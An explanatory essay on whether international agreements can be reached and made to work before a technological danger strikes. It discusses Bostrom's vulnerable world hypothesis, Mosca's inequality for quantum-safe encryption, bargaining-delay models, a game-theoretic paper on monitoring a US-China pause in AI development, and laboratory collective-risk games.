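# Can international cooperation respond in time once a technological danger becomes visible?

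## Bostrom's argument about timing

Governments deal with dangerous technologies partly through agreements to ban a weapon, phase out a chemical, or let foreign inspectors into each other's plants. They often start negotiating only after a danger has come to light, and the talks can take years. Whether they can still reach an agreement in time depends on how fast they move and how much time the danger allows.

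In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 article in *Global Policy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom is sceptical that international cooperation can respond in time. He warns against relying on "spontaneous ad hoc international cooperation", meaning cooperation that states improvise after a danger appears, with no institution or plan already in place. This warning depends on a view of technology that he sets out earlier in the article. It takes up only about a page near the end, and much of the press coverage focused on a different part, about mass surveillance.

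### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and nobody can put a ball back, because a technology cannot be un-invented.

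Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, it is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half of that 15 per cent.

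The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features. States cannot watch their citizens closely enough to make a forbidden act virtually impossible. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital security interests are at stake. Motives also vary widely. Many people and governments pursue money, power or convenience, while a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

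Bostrom sorts the dangers by who would do the damage. In the scenario he calls "easy nukes", individuals would do it, because anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Hardly anybody wants to destroy a city, but somebody would do it if everyone had the means.

In the "safe first strike" scenario, the danger comes from the incentives of a few powerful states. Suppose missile submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect, so that whichever side attacked first would come through relatively unharmed. Fear that the other side was about to attack could then be enough to start a war, even if neither side wanted one.

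In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, and the ordinary choices of drivers and electricity users add up to 15 or 20 degrees of warming without any powerful actor being involved. Bostrom guesses that a personal gain of less than 1 per cent of income might be enough to tempt half the world's people into an act that would be ruinous if that many people did it.

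Bostrom adds a category for pure accidents, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet. Better cooperation would not prevent such accidents, because even well-coordinated actors would judge the experiment safe and go ahead.

Agreement between states matters most for the strategic and the cumulative dangers. It also matters for some versions of "easy nukes". If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country without safeguards would put everyone else at risk.

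### Why waiting might not work

Bostrom's general remedy for dangers that states create or tolerate is global governance strong enough to hold states to an agreement, even when they have powerful reasons to cheat or stay out. He grants that such governance could have bad consequences, which makes waiting attractive. If the world could build the necessary institutions once a danger became clearly visible, it would not need to build them now and live with the drawbacks in the meantime.

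His reply begins with the work that states would have to do once a danger becomes visible. Somebody has to explain the danger, justify an arrangement and answer objections, since people who accept that the danger is real may still doubt the proposed solution. The parties then have to negotiate the terms and details, set up institutions to carry them out, bring the arrangement into force and make it work. The response time is the total time these steps take.

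Bostrom thinks that holdouts and domestic opposition can delay progress on international cooperation "for decades". A holdout is a state that delays or refuses to join an agreement, often to obtain better terms. He adds that by the time one reluctant country is ready, another that had agreed may have changed its mind. An arrangement that requires every major state therefore needs them all to be willing at once, which is harder than persuading each of them at some point.

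The response time has to be compared with the window, which is the time between a vulnerability becoming clear to those who must act and the point when stabilising measures must be working. A vulnerability here is a technology, or a flaw in one, that makes very large harm likely unless people take protective measures. The argument about timing applies even if the harm falls short of Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity. A stabilising measure is anything that must be working to prevent the harm, such as a ban, inspections or a repair, so a signed text does not count until the measures in it are working.

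Bostrom observes that the window could be short or even negative, meaning that measures would be needed before the danger is clear to those who must act. He gives two ways this might happen.

One is denial. In a variant of "worse global warming", greenhouse gases build up for a long time with little visible effect, and then temperatures rise sharply. People who prefer not to believe the forecasts can keep doing so until it is too late.

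A second problem is what Bostrom calls an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. He illustrates it with an alternative history of Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Suppose Szilard had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He could not persuade many colleagues to stop publishing without giving his reasons, and giving them would spread the recipe. A government that wanted a treaty would face the same dilemma with every foreign ministry and parliament whose consent it sought.

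Bostrom measures the time available for a response from when a vulnerability is clearly visible "to all", which is stricter than the definition of the window given above. A few governments might understand a danger while keeping the details from the public, and they could begin work before it was visible to all. For some secret dangers, the window may therefore be longer than Bostrom's phrase suggests, provided that the few who know are the ones who have to act.

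The test that follows is simple to state:

**Cooperation is in time only if response time is shorter than the window.**

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose a new technique makes a very destructive weapon cheap to build. The main governments accept this in month 0, and rival states will have usable weapons in month 36 unless inspectors are working in every relevant plant by then.

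| Stage | Months it takes | Month in which it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining why an arrangement is necessary | 6 | 6 |
| Negotiating and signing a treaty | 14 | 20 |
| Ratification, up to entry into force | 10 | 30 |
| Hiring and equipping the inspectors | 12 | 42 |

A treaty enters into force when it becomes legally binding, usually after a set number of states have ratified it. In the example, this happens six months before the 36-month window closes, so the treaty looks like a success. But the response time is 42 months, so the inspectors start work six months too late.

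Small changes could make the result better or worse. If one holdout bargained for another year and a half, the process would finish in month 60. If states began hiring inspectors at signing instead of after ratification, the inspectors would be ready in month 32 and the arrangement would hold. Export controls that delayed the weapon by nine months would also be enough. But if denial kept governments from accepting the danger until month 40, the window would be minus four months, and even the fastest negotiation would be too late.

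Bostrom gives no figures of this kind and does not discuss whether the stages can overlap, which determines the outcome in the example. He does discuss ways to gain time. A dangerous technique may at first require special equipment and training, so that several years pass before an average person can use it, and closer screening of laboratory staff could lower the risk during those years. He also argues for slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, and notes that in some scenarios even a month's delay could matter.

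### The evidence Bostrom offers

Bostrom's argument rests on very few historical cases, mainly the Cold War. For decades the two superpowers faced possible nuclear annihilation, whether by accident or through a crisis that ran out of control, and all sides accepted that the threat was real. Getting rid of most of the weapons would have cut the risk substantially and, Bostrom estimates, could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. A footnote adds that efforts on global warming "do not inspire confidence", but that the Montreal Protocol dealt successfully with the depletion of the ozone layer.

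Two of Bostrom's three examples are disappointments and one is a success. He doesn't say how long each took or why he chose them. The success is in a footnote, but it is important because it shows that states can sometimes solve a global problem by treaty.

The Cold War is also an awkward case for a claim about speed. States failed for a long time to remove a danger that everyone could see, but the catastrophe did not come, so nobody can say how long they had to act or whether that time has run out. Earlier in the article, Bostrom reports a common view among nuclear strategists that complicates the lesson further. On this view, both superpowers had reasonably secure second-strike forces by the mid-1960s, able to retaliate after a surprise attack, and this made the standoff more stable. Each side had thus found a partial stabilising measure without an agreement to disarm. Bostrom concedes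 in footnotes that total disarmament might also have required provisions on conventional forces, and that nuclear weapons may have saved money overall by holding down other military spending.

An optimist could reply that the nuclear danger was not great enough to make states act, and that a worse one would be. Bostrom answers "perhaps", but calls this shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilisation. A more dangerous technology might produce more will to act, but it might also give states stronger reasons to use it, or to stay out of any agreement that restrained them. He has no evidence on which effect would be larger. Elsewhere in the article, he does expect strong support for drastic measures after several spectacular warning shots, meaning events short of catastrophe that make a larger future danger plain to governments or the public. Without such events, he thinks, the will to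 act "may never materialize".

One actor could impose the measures on everybody else, which would be quicker than reaching agreement. Bostrom points out in a footnote that if an actor is strong enough to do this alone, the world presumably already has a weak or latent form of global governance. Imposition therefore does not solve the problem of timing, because the dominant power has to exist before the danger does. In the main text, he remarks that such a power would in theory meet the requirements of his hypothesis if it could impose a scheme on the rest of the world in a sufficiently dire emergency, but he does not say that this would be a good way to run the world.

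### How much the argument claims

Bostrom's conclusion is mild: these considerations "suggest that it is problematic to rely on" improvised cooperation. He does not claim that such cooperation must fail, or even that it usually does. *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a later version for the magazine *Aeon*, is milder still. In it, Bostrom and van der Merwe write that relying on such cooperation "might not be wise". They leave out the holdouts and the negative window, and their only historical support is the Cold War. They do define effective global governance, as a world order with one decision-making entity. That entity could be a world government, a sufficiently powerful hegemon, or a highly robust system of cooperation between states. They do not choose among these.

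Bostrom calls the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Some critics take him to be urging more. In *Existential security*, an essay on what happens when scholars treat threats to humanity as security issues, Hobson and Corry (2023) describe him as advocating extensive exceptional measures as a matter of urgency. They have some grounds for this, since Bostrom writes that fundamental changes in policing or global governance may be the only way to get general protection. But he presents this as one reason for such changes, which other considerations might outweigh, and he declines to give an overall verdict. The passage on timing commits him to even less, since a reader could accept every step of it and conclude only that states should do some of the work early.

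Other replies concern how long the window will be or how often the problem will arise. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, wrote that he had yet to see a data series in which individuals and small groups become able to do more damage over time. If there is no such trend, dangers like "easy nukes" may be rare, but we would still not know how quickly governments would respond to one. Hanson's other complaint, that extreme cases make poor guides to policy, is more apt, because Bostrom shows that a window could be short or negative but does not estimate how often it would be. Hanson also worries that existing governance handles extreme scenarios especially badly, which if anything strengthens the case against improvising.

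In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković asks why anyone should wait for threats to appear on the horizon. He wants researchers to map the space of possible technologies and locate the dangerous ones in advance. A good map would lengthen the window for a response by opening it earlier. It could also run into Szilard's difficulty, since a map of black balls would be risky to publish. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can create information hazards.

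The hypothesis as a whole is hard to test. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that it concerns all possible future technologies, far more than anyone could explore. He sets a "Friendly World Hypothesis" beside it, on which capabilities that make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to arise, and he treats the two as positions on a continuum. The claim about timing is more tractable, because past dangers have dates and so do the agreements that answered them. To judge it, one would have to know:

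- how long states have taken to get from clear evidence of a danger to working measures, and which stages used up the time;
- whether a close deadline hurries states along or gives holdouts more to bargain with;
- whether people cooperate when they know that disaster lies past some threshold but not exactly where the threshold is;
- what the quick agreements had in common, and whether the slow ones lacked time or lacked will, since more warning would help only with the former;
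- how much scientists and companies can do without a treaty, and how fast;
- how governments are responding to a danger whose window may be open now, with artificial intelligence the current case;
- which parts of the work states can finish before a danger is visible, and what that costs them if the danger never comes.

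## Models of delay and deadlines

Bostrom compares two lengths of time, but he doesn't explain what makes either of them long or short. Cryptographers have a formula for calculating a deadline, and economists and political scientists have models of why negotiations drag on. None of these can predict how long a particular treaty will take, but they show which features of a danger, or of a deal to address it, slow states down.

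### When the deadline comes before the danger

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers would take far too long to solve. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of them, because it would use quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster. Michele Mosca warned in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015) that organisations need to replace this encryption before such machines exist, and even sooner if their data must stay secret for a long time.

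Cryptographers call the rule behind this warning Mosca's inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until somebody can break it. If x + y is greater than z, it is already too late to protect all the data.

Suppose messages must stay secret for 10 years (x), replacing the encryption takes 8 years (y), and a code-breaking machine arrives in 15 years (z). An organisation that starts today finishes the replacement in year 8. A message it sends just before then, under the old encryption, must stay secret until year 18. The machine arrives in year 15, so the message is exposed for the last three years of that period. The same problem affects everything the organisation sends under the old encryption between year 5 and year 8.

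This happens because a spy can record encrypted messages now, store them, and decrypt them once the machine exists. Better encryption protects later messages but not the copies the spy already has. The deadline is therefore z − x, or year 5, even though nobody can break the code until year 15. If the organisation understands the danger today, its window is five years and its response time is eight.

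For data that must stay secret for 20 years, the window z − x is minus five years, so the new encryption should have been working five years ago. Even an instant replacement would leave the messages of the past five years exposed. In Bostrom's imagined climate, gases build up for decades before temperatures jump, so people likewise commit themselves to the harm long before they feel it.

Encryption takes a long time to replace because so many other systems depend on it. In *Quantum Computing*, the Global Risk Institute contrasts broken cryptography with an ordinary software bug, which programmers can patch once they find it. Broken cryptography can be fixed quickly only if a replacement is already in place, and a replacement generally takes years to develop.

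The formula's weak point is z, which nobody knows. If the machine arrived in year 20 instead of year 15, the organisation in the example would have two years to spare. Waiting for a better estimate is risky because the estimate may only become precise when the machine is nearly finished.

Mosca's y, the time it takes to switch to quantum-safe encryption, depends mostly on engineering, and a company can switch its own systems without waiting for a treaty. When states need an agreement, the response time also includes the time they spend arguing over what each will give up.

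### Why bargaining takes so long

*Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen, 1989) tries to explain why governments with large deficits and high inflation put off decisions that everyone knows they'll have to make. In the cases it discusses, most politicians agreed that taxes had to rise or spending had to fall, but they disagreed about who should pay. After the First World War, right-wing parties in France, Germany and Italy wanted proportional income taxes and taxes on goods, while left-wing parties wanted levies on wealth and more progressive income taxes.

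Alesina and Drazen model this as a war of attrition, an idea from biology in which two animals fight over a prize until one gives up. Each group hopes the other will concede first and take the larger share of the burden. At every moment, each group compares what it would lose by holding out a little longer with the expected gain, which is the chance that the other side is about to concede multiplied by what the group would save if that happened. It concedes when the two are equal.

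Neither group knows how much the delay is hurting the other. The longer neither concedes, the tougher each believes the other to be, and eventually the group that suffers most gives in. Waiting is therefore rational for each group, although both would be better off reaching the same settlement on the first day.

Two of the results matter for international agreements. First, if the burden is split equally, no group gains by waiting, so they settle immediately. The more unequal the split, the longer the expected delay. Second, anything that makes the delay easier to bear prolongs it. For example, a country that links wages and prices to inflation suffers less from inflation, so its politicians can argue for longer.

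The paper's historical evidence is suggestive. The French programme that succeeded in 1926 was quite similar to one that had failed in 1924, and several failed German attempts resembled the programme that worked in November 1923. If the model is right, a plan could succeed without being better than earlier ones, once the losing side got tired of waiting. But Alesina and Drazen chose these cases to motivate their model, and they accept that no single model explains every delay.

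A simple example shows how much the losses from waiting matter. Two states need an agreement, and each loses 1 unit a month while they disagree. The first to concede loses 4 units more than the other. Both know these amounts, but neither knows exactly when the other will concede.

A state is undecided between conceding and holding out for another month when the chance that its rival concedes in that month, multiplied by the 4 it would gain, equals the 1 it loses by waiting. Each state therefore concedes at a rate of 1/4 a month. If one state's rate were higher, the other would wait, and if it were lower, the other would concede immediately. Since either state can end the dispute, the combined rate is 1/2 a month and the average delay is 2 months.

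If disagreement costs each state only 0.1 a month, each concedes at a rate of 1/40 a month, so the combined rate is 1/20 and the average delay is 20 months. The chance that the states are still deadlocked after six months rises from 5 per cent to 74 per cent.

The states lose as much even when delay hurts them less per unit of time. Each loses 2 on average in both versions, so together they waste the whole 4 they were fighting over. When delay hurts less, the loss is spread over ten times as long, which is harmless unless a deadline falls in that period.

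A danger that does no harm until it strikes gives states very little reason to hurry, though they may still count the risk as a loss. If leaders believe that each month of delay carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster in which their country would lose 100, their expected loss is 1 a month, as in the fast version of the example. If they put the chance at 0.1 per cent, their expected loss is 0.1 a month, as in the slow version. How quickly they concede depends on what they believe about the risk, so a warning shot could speed up a negotiation even if the danger hadn't changed.

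A known deadline doesn't ensure that the states act in time. If the disaster can't happen before month 36, both can hold out until shortly before then. At that point each would rather pay the extra 4 than suffer the disaster, but each would still prefer that the other paid, and there is some chance that neither gives way. If inspectors need a year to prepare, the last safe moment comes earlier, at month 24. Experimenters have studied how people behave when they don't know exactly where such a threshold lies.

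### A long future makes the terms worth fighting over

A standard view in international relations is that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. A state that cheats can expect retaliation later, and if it cares about the future, this may be enough to deter it. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon accepts this but argues that the expectation of long dealings also makes agreements harder to reach.

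In his model, two states first fight a war of attrition over which of two possible deals to adopt. They then have to keep to the deal, although either could gain by cheating until the other noticed. A deal is easier to enforce if the states care more about the future, can detect cheating quickly, or would suffer more from a collapse of cooperation.

But in the first stage, a state that cares about the future also expects to gain more from the better deal, because it will enjoy the advantage for longer. It also minds waiting less, since an agreement next year is worth almost as much to it as one today. Both effects make it hold out. In the model, expected delay is inversely proportional to the discount rate, the rate at which a state marks down future benefits, so halving that rate doubles the delay.

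Fearon gives an example in which winning the dispute is 20 per cent better than losing it and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. Even in the slowest equilibrium, they agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, his formula gives a 39 per cent chance of agreement within a year. In this example, delays occur between two patient states that both want an agreement and could enforce it.

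Governments usually want controls on dangerous technology to last, and this can delay agreement. States have more reason to hold out for better terms in a treaty that fixes how many weapons each side may keep for the next 50 years than in one that covers only next year. Fearon finds that states should settle faster when the gains from cooperating will soon run out, as when central banks act together to steady a currency. States might therefore agree on a temporary freeze faster than on a permanent ban, although they would have to keep renewing it.

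The model allows only two possible deals, which probably exaggerates the deadlock, since real states can settle on something in between. In economic models where bargainers can make any offer and know each other's costs, they typically agree at once. When the costs are secret, some models still produce long delays because a tough state has to hold out to prove that it is tough. Fearon concedes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer here. He lists other causes of delay, such as technical complexity, scientific disagreement and the time leaders need to build support at home.

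He finds some support for his view in case studies of arms control, trade and finance, where settling who would back down was often at least as hard as overcoming the fear of cheating. This could partly reflect which negotiations people study. If states think they could never enforce an agreement, they have little reason to negotiate seriously, so researchers who look only at serious negotiations will see few disputes about enforcement. The rarity of such disputes doesn't show that inspections are unimportant.

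### Getting an agreement accepted at home

Fearon treats each state as a single bargainer. In practice, a government has to win support for an agreement from its parliament, ministries, businesses and voters. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam calls this a two-level game, in which a leader negotiates with foreign governments at one table and with domestic groups at another.

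Putnam's main concept is the win-set, the set of agreements that a country's domestic groups would accept if the alternative were no agreement. Two countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap. They also have to approve the same text. If one parliament amends it, the negotiators have to reopen the international talks, which takes more time.

Suppose two countries are negotiating how many inspections to allow each year. One parliament will accept up to 60 and the other insists on at least 40, so both would accept any number from 40 to 60. If the first parliament lowers its limit to 45, its negotiator gets a better deal, because the other side has to settle for between 40 and 45. But if it lowers the limit to 35, no agreement is possible.

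A government can gain in negotiations by having a difficult parliament, or by exaggerating how difficult its parliament is. During the talks over the Panama Canal, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. The tactic is risky, since the two sides can end up with no deal that both would ratify. Putnam describes how Britain and Argentina negotiated several tentative agreements over the Falkland Islands before the war, but one government or the other rejected each of them.

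Putnam argues that the less domestic groups stand to lose without an agreement, the smaller the win-set, meaning the set of agreements that could be ratified at home. A danger that attracts little attention therefore slows states down in two ways, because negotiators have less reason to concede to each other and parliaments have less reason to accept the agreement they reach.

Domestic disagreement sometimes helps countries cooperate, however. At the 1978 Bonn summit, Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices. Putnam argues that the deal succeeded because a powerful minority in each government already wanted what the other countries were asking for, and foreign pressure helped that minority win the argument at home. The US only brought its oil prices up to world levels in 1981, about three years later.

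Legislators can also shorten the process in advance. After Congress refused to ratify part of an earlier trade deal, a 1974 law guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on new ones. This removed the risk that Congress would amend an agreement line by line, and it applied before anyone knew what the next agreement would say.

### When cooperation can be quick

States can settle some problems almost immediately because nobody gains by breaking the agreement. Game theorists call these coordination problems. For example, drivers keep to the correct side of the road without inspectors because they want to drive on the same side as everybody else. Scott Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, argues that states struggle to cooperate voluntarily and to enforce agreements, but coordinate relatively easily.

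People can sometimes coordinate without talking. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet somebody in New York if they had made no arrangements. Most chose Grand Central Station at noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, a choice that stands out so clearly that each person expects the others to make it.

A focal point, meaning an obvious compromise such as an equal split or the terms of an earlier treaty, can help states agree even if they want different things. A state holds out because it hopes the other side will give in, and a focal point makes that hope less realistic. Fearon accepts that focal points might speed up agreement. But he thinks it is misleading to sort international problems into those that need coordination and those that need enforcement, because most involve an argument over terms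 followed by a temptation to cheat. Air traffic rules, which are largely self-enforcing, are one of his few exceptions.

The speed of a response also depends on how many states have to contribute. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) studies global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped to provide them. It sorts these goods by whether they depend on the largest single contribution, the smallest, or the total. If three countries contribute 5, 3 and 0, the world gets 5 in the first case, 0 in the second and 8 in the third.

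Deflecting an asteroid takes one successful effort. A country with the right rockets could do it without a treaty, and would have good reason to if the asteroid threatened its own territory. The speed of the response would depend on how quickly that country's engineers could work. A vaccine or a software patch can work similarly if its maker is willing to share it.

Eradicating polio depends on the weakest contributor, because a single country where the virus still spreads can reinfect the others. This gives a holdout a lot of power. But each country's effort becomes more worthwhile as the others finish theirs. The last country may also lack money more than will, in which case the others can pay.

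Limiting climate change depends on the total of all countries' emissions cuts. No single small country can ruin the effort, but each country is tempted to leave the expensive cuts to others.

Barrett (2007) gives a separate chapter to mutual restraint, meaning agreements about what states should not do, which include bans on dangerous technologies. Such a ban depends on its weakest member if one violator could cause the disaster, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes", but one violator matters much less if the harm adds up gradually. Two equally severe dangers could therefore require very different response times, depending on whether one country can fix the problem alone or every country must act.

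### A pause that gets harder to police

The deadlines discussed so far are for reaching an agreement and making it work. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), describes a timing problem that begins once states have agreed, using the example of a pause in the development of advanced AI.

The paper takes its policy question from Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence. They pause development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited facilities.

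Gan's model has a leader and a follower six months behind. If the leader stopped and the follower carried on, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. It would take longer than six months because the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress by picking up ideas from the leader, and it has less to pick up as it gets closer.

If both countries pause, the gap between their AI systems stays the same, but they keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. With this extra computing power, a follower that starts a secret project one year into the pause can reach the leader's level in 8.6 months instead of 12. If it starts two years in, it needs only 5.7 months.

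Gan calls the time available to answer a rival's secret advance the "response window". It opens when a country starts to cheat, whether or not anybody has noticed, and it matters only while an agreement is in place. We can use it to judge whether states can keep a pause going. The window defined earlier, which runs from a danger becoming clear to the point when protective measures must be working, is for judging whether they can set up a pause in time.

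To find out how long the pause would last, Gan assigns each country a payoff for each outcome:

- 2.5 if both countries pause;
- 3.2 for a country that advances secretly and gets away with it;
- 1.0 if both race;
- 0.6 for a country that stays paused while its rival advances.

These numbers come from further assumptions. Each country values survival at 1 and complete strategic control at 4, and the two share control equally if both pause or both develop AI. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one develops AI and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. When both pause, for example, each has a 90 per cent chance of receiving 3, made up of 1 for survival and 2 for its half of control. That chance is worth 2.7, and subtracting 0.2 for pausing leaves 2.5.

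A country that cheats and gets caught in time faces a renewed race, worth 1.0. If inspectors have a 32 per cent chance of catching it within the response window, that is enough to lower its expected payoff from cheating to 2.5, the same as it gets by cooperating. As the window shrinks, keeping that chance requires faster monitoring, which costs more.

Each country gains 1.5 from the pause and will not pay more than that for monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, they can afford enough monitoring as long as the response window is at least 6.89 months. The window is shorter than that after month 18.9.

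| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Detection rate needed per month | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country, so both would rather race than pay for the monitoring needed at month 24. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries could support cooperation through month 31.8. By then, too little of the example's 36-month pause would remain for a cheat to overtake the leader. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries could never support an agreement, because the critical value would be 13.8 months and the response window starts at 12.

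The exact months shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the monitoring cost is also a chosen input. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan's example also freezes AI at an earlier stage than Plan A does, when the leader's systems can automate machine-learning engineering. "Supportable" means only that cooperation is one possible equilibrium, while racing remains another. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time.

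The result depends on the risks that Gan assumes. In the model's main simulation of AI development, a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 40 per cent in the game. With the simulated risks, restarting would at first be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat, so the threat to restart wouldn't deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes the threat believable, and cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

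Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader would be decisive. But in the simulation, a follower that cheats from the start gets ahead only temporarily. The leader restarts in month 36 and still reaches the most advanced stage first. The follower would gain from cheating only if it could do something valuable with its brief lead.

More evenly matched rivals would have less time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, which is already below the critical value on the first day. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible. In the main example, a two-month delay in restarting moves the last supportable date from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

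The countries could also make the pause more valuable to both by agreeing to do the same amount of safety research, if each could check that the other was doing it. Gan estimates that cooperation would then last until month 25.5. Plan A's pause is five years long, so this alone would not sustain it.

A more direct remedy is to limit chips. Gan treats the growth of computing power as given. If the agreement stopped both sides from adding computing power, a follower that began cheating late in the pause would have no more of it than one that began early, so its catch-up time in the model would stop shrinking as the pause went on. But inspectors would then have to find any new data centre that either country tried to hide.

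## Laboratory games and simulated crises

In the bargaining models, states delay because each hopes that another will pay. Economists and psychologists have used real money to test whether people behave this way. They give a small group a shared target and a deadline, and take the players' money away if the group falls short. Policy researchers use a looser method and have officials and experts act out a crisis around a table. These exercises mostly produce lists of what the participants wished they had prepared, rather than the success rates that the games provide.

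### The collective-risk game

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the best-known of these games in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Students played in groups of six, each starting with 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, every player put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a climate account and then saw what the others had given. If the account held at least 120 euros at the end, the players kept whatever money they had left. If it held less, they lost it all with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group. Players knew this probability from the start.

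Nobody got their contributions back in either case. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* explains that, in the original game, the money from successful groups paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

A player who gave a fair share of 20 euros, or 2 a round, kept 20. A player who gave nothing kept 40, but if the group failed, that 40 was worth an average of 4 euros at a 90 per cent risk of losing it, 20 at 50 per cent and 36 at 10 per cent.

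| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Left if everyone gives a fair share (euros) | Average left if nobody gives (euros) | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 20 | 36 | 0 of 10 |

Missing the target was sensible when the risk of loss was 10 per cent, because protecting the money cost more than the expected loss. At 50 per cent, reaching the target and missing it were worth the same on average. Everyone clearly gained from reaching the target only at 90 per cent, and half the groups facing that risk still missed it.

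Many groups fell just short of the target, which *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* describes as the worst possible result. A player in such a group who had given 18 euros had 22 left, but with a 90 per cent risk of losing it all, that was worth only 2.20 euros on average. The same player could have expected 4 euros after giving nothing.

Bostrom considers the reply that states would act if the danger were worse. The game gives this some support, since five times as many groups succeeded at 90 per cent risk as at 50 per cent. But the players knew the odds, the deadline and the exact sum they had to raise, while governments facing a new technology may know none of these.

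### Not knowing where the danger begins

People can be unsure how bad a disaster would be, or unsure how much they must do to prevent it. Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) compared these two kinds of uncertainty in an experiment with 400 students in 40 groups of ten.

Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at 10 cents each and ten at 1 euro each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each of the ten players, whoever had bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost 15 euros. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but they could break these pledges.

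If everybody bought 15 chips, each player finished 16.50 euros better off than if nobody bought any. In a second version, the threshold was still 150 chips but the loss could be anything from 10 to 20 euros. In a third, the loss was 15 euros but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. In a fourth, both the loss and the threshold were uncertain. A computerised wheel picked the unknown numbers after the players had bought their chips.

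| What the players didn't know | Average pledge per player (chips) | Average purchase per player (chips) | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.7 | 15.1 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 14.4 | 15.6 | 10 of 10 |
| Location of the threshold | 15.8 | 7.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 15.5 | 8.0 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the loss did no harm, but when the threshold was uncertain, players promised slightly more chips than when it was known and bought about half as many. Four of those 20 groups bought enough to have some chance of escaping the loss, but that chance was at most 20 per cent, and none of them escaped.

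The reason is how much one more chip was worth to its buyer. If the group needed exactly 150 chips and had 149, a player who paid 1 euro for the last one avoided a loss of 15 euros. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range cut the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. That was worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also got the usual 5 cents back. A selfish player wouldn't pay 1 euro to gain 20 cents, but each chip was worth 2 euros to the ten players together, so they were all worse off when nobody bought any.

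The best plan for the whole group was to buy all 200 chips, but only 29 per cent of the players proposed this when the threshold alone was uncertain. Questionnaire answers suggested that many players proposed a lower target because they thought the others would find it more credible.

Even when players knew the threshold, one unreliable member could still make a group fail. In both groups that failed with full information, a single player bought far fewer chips than they had pledged.

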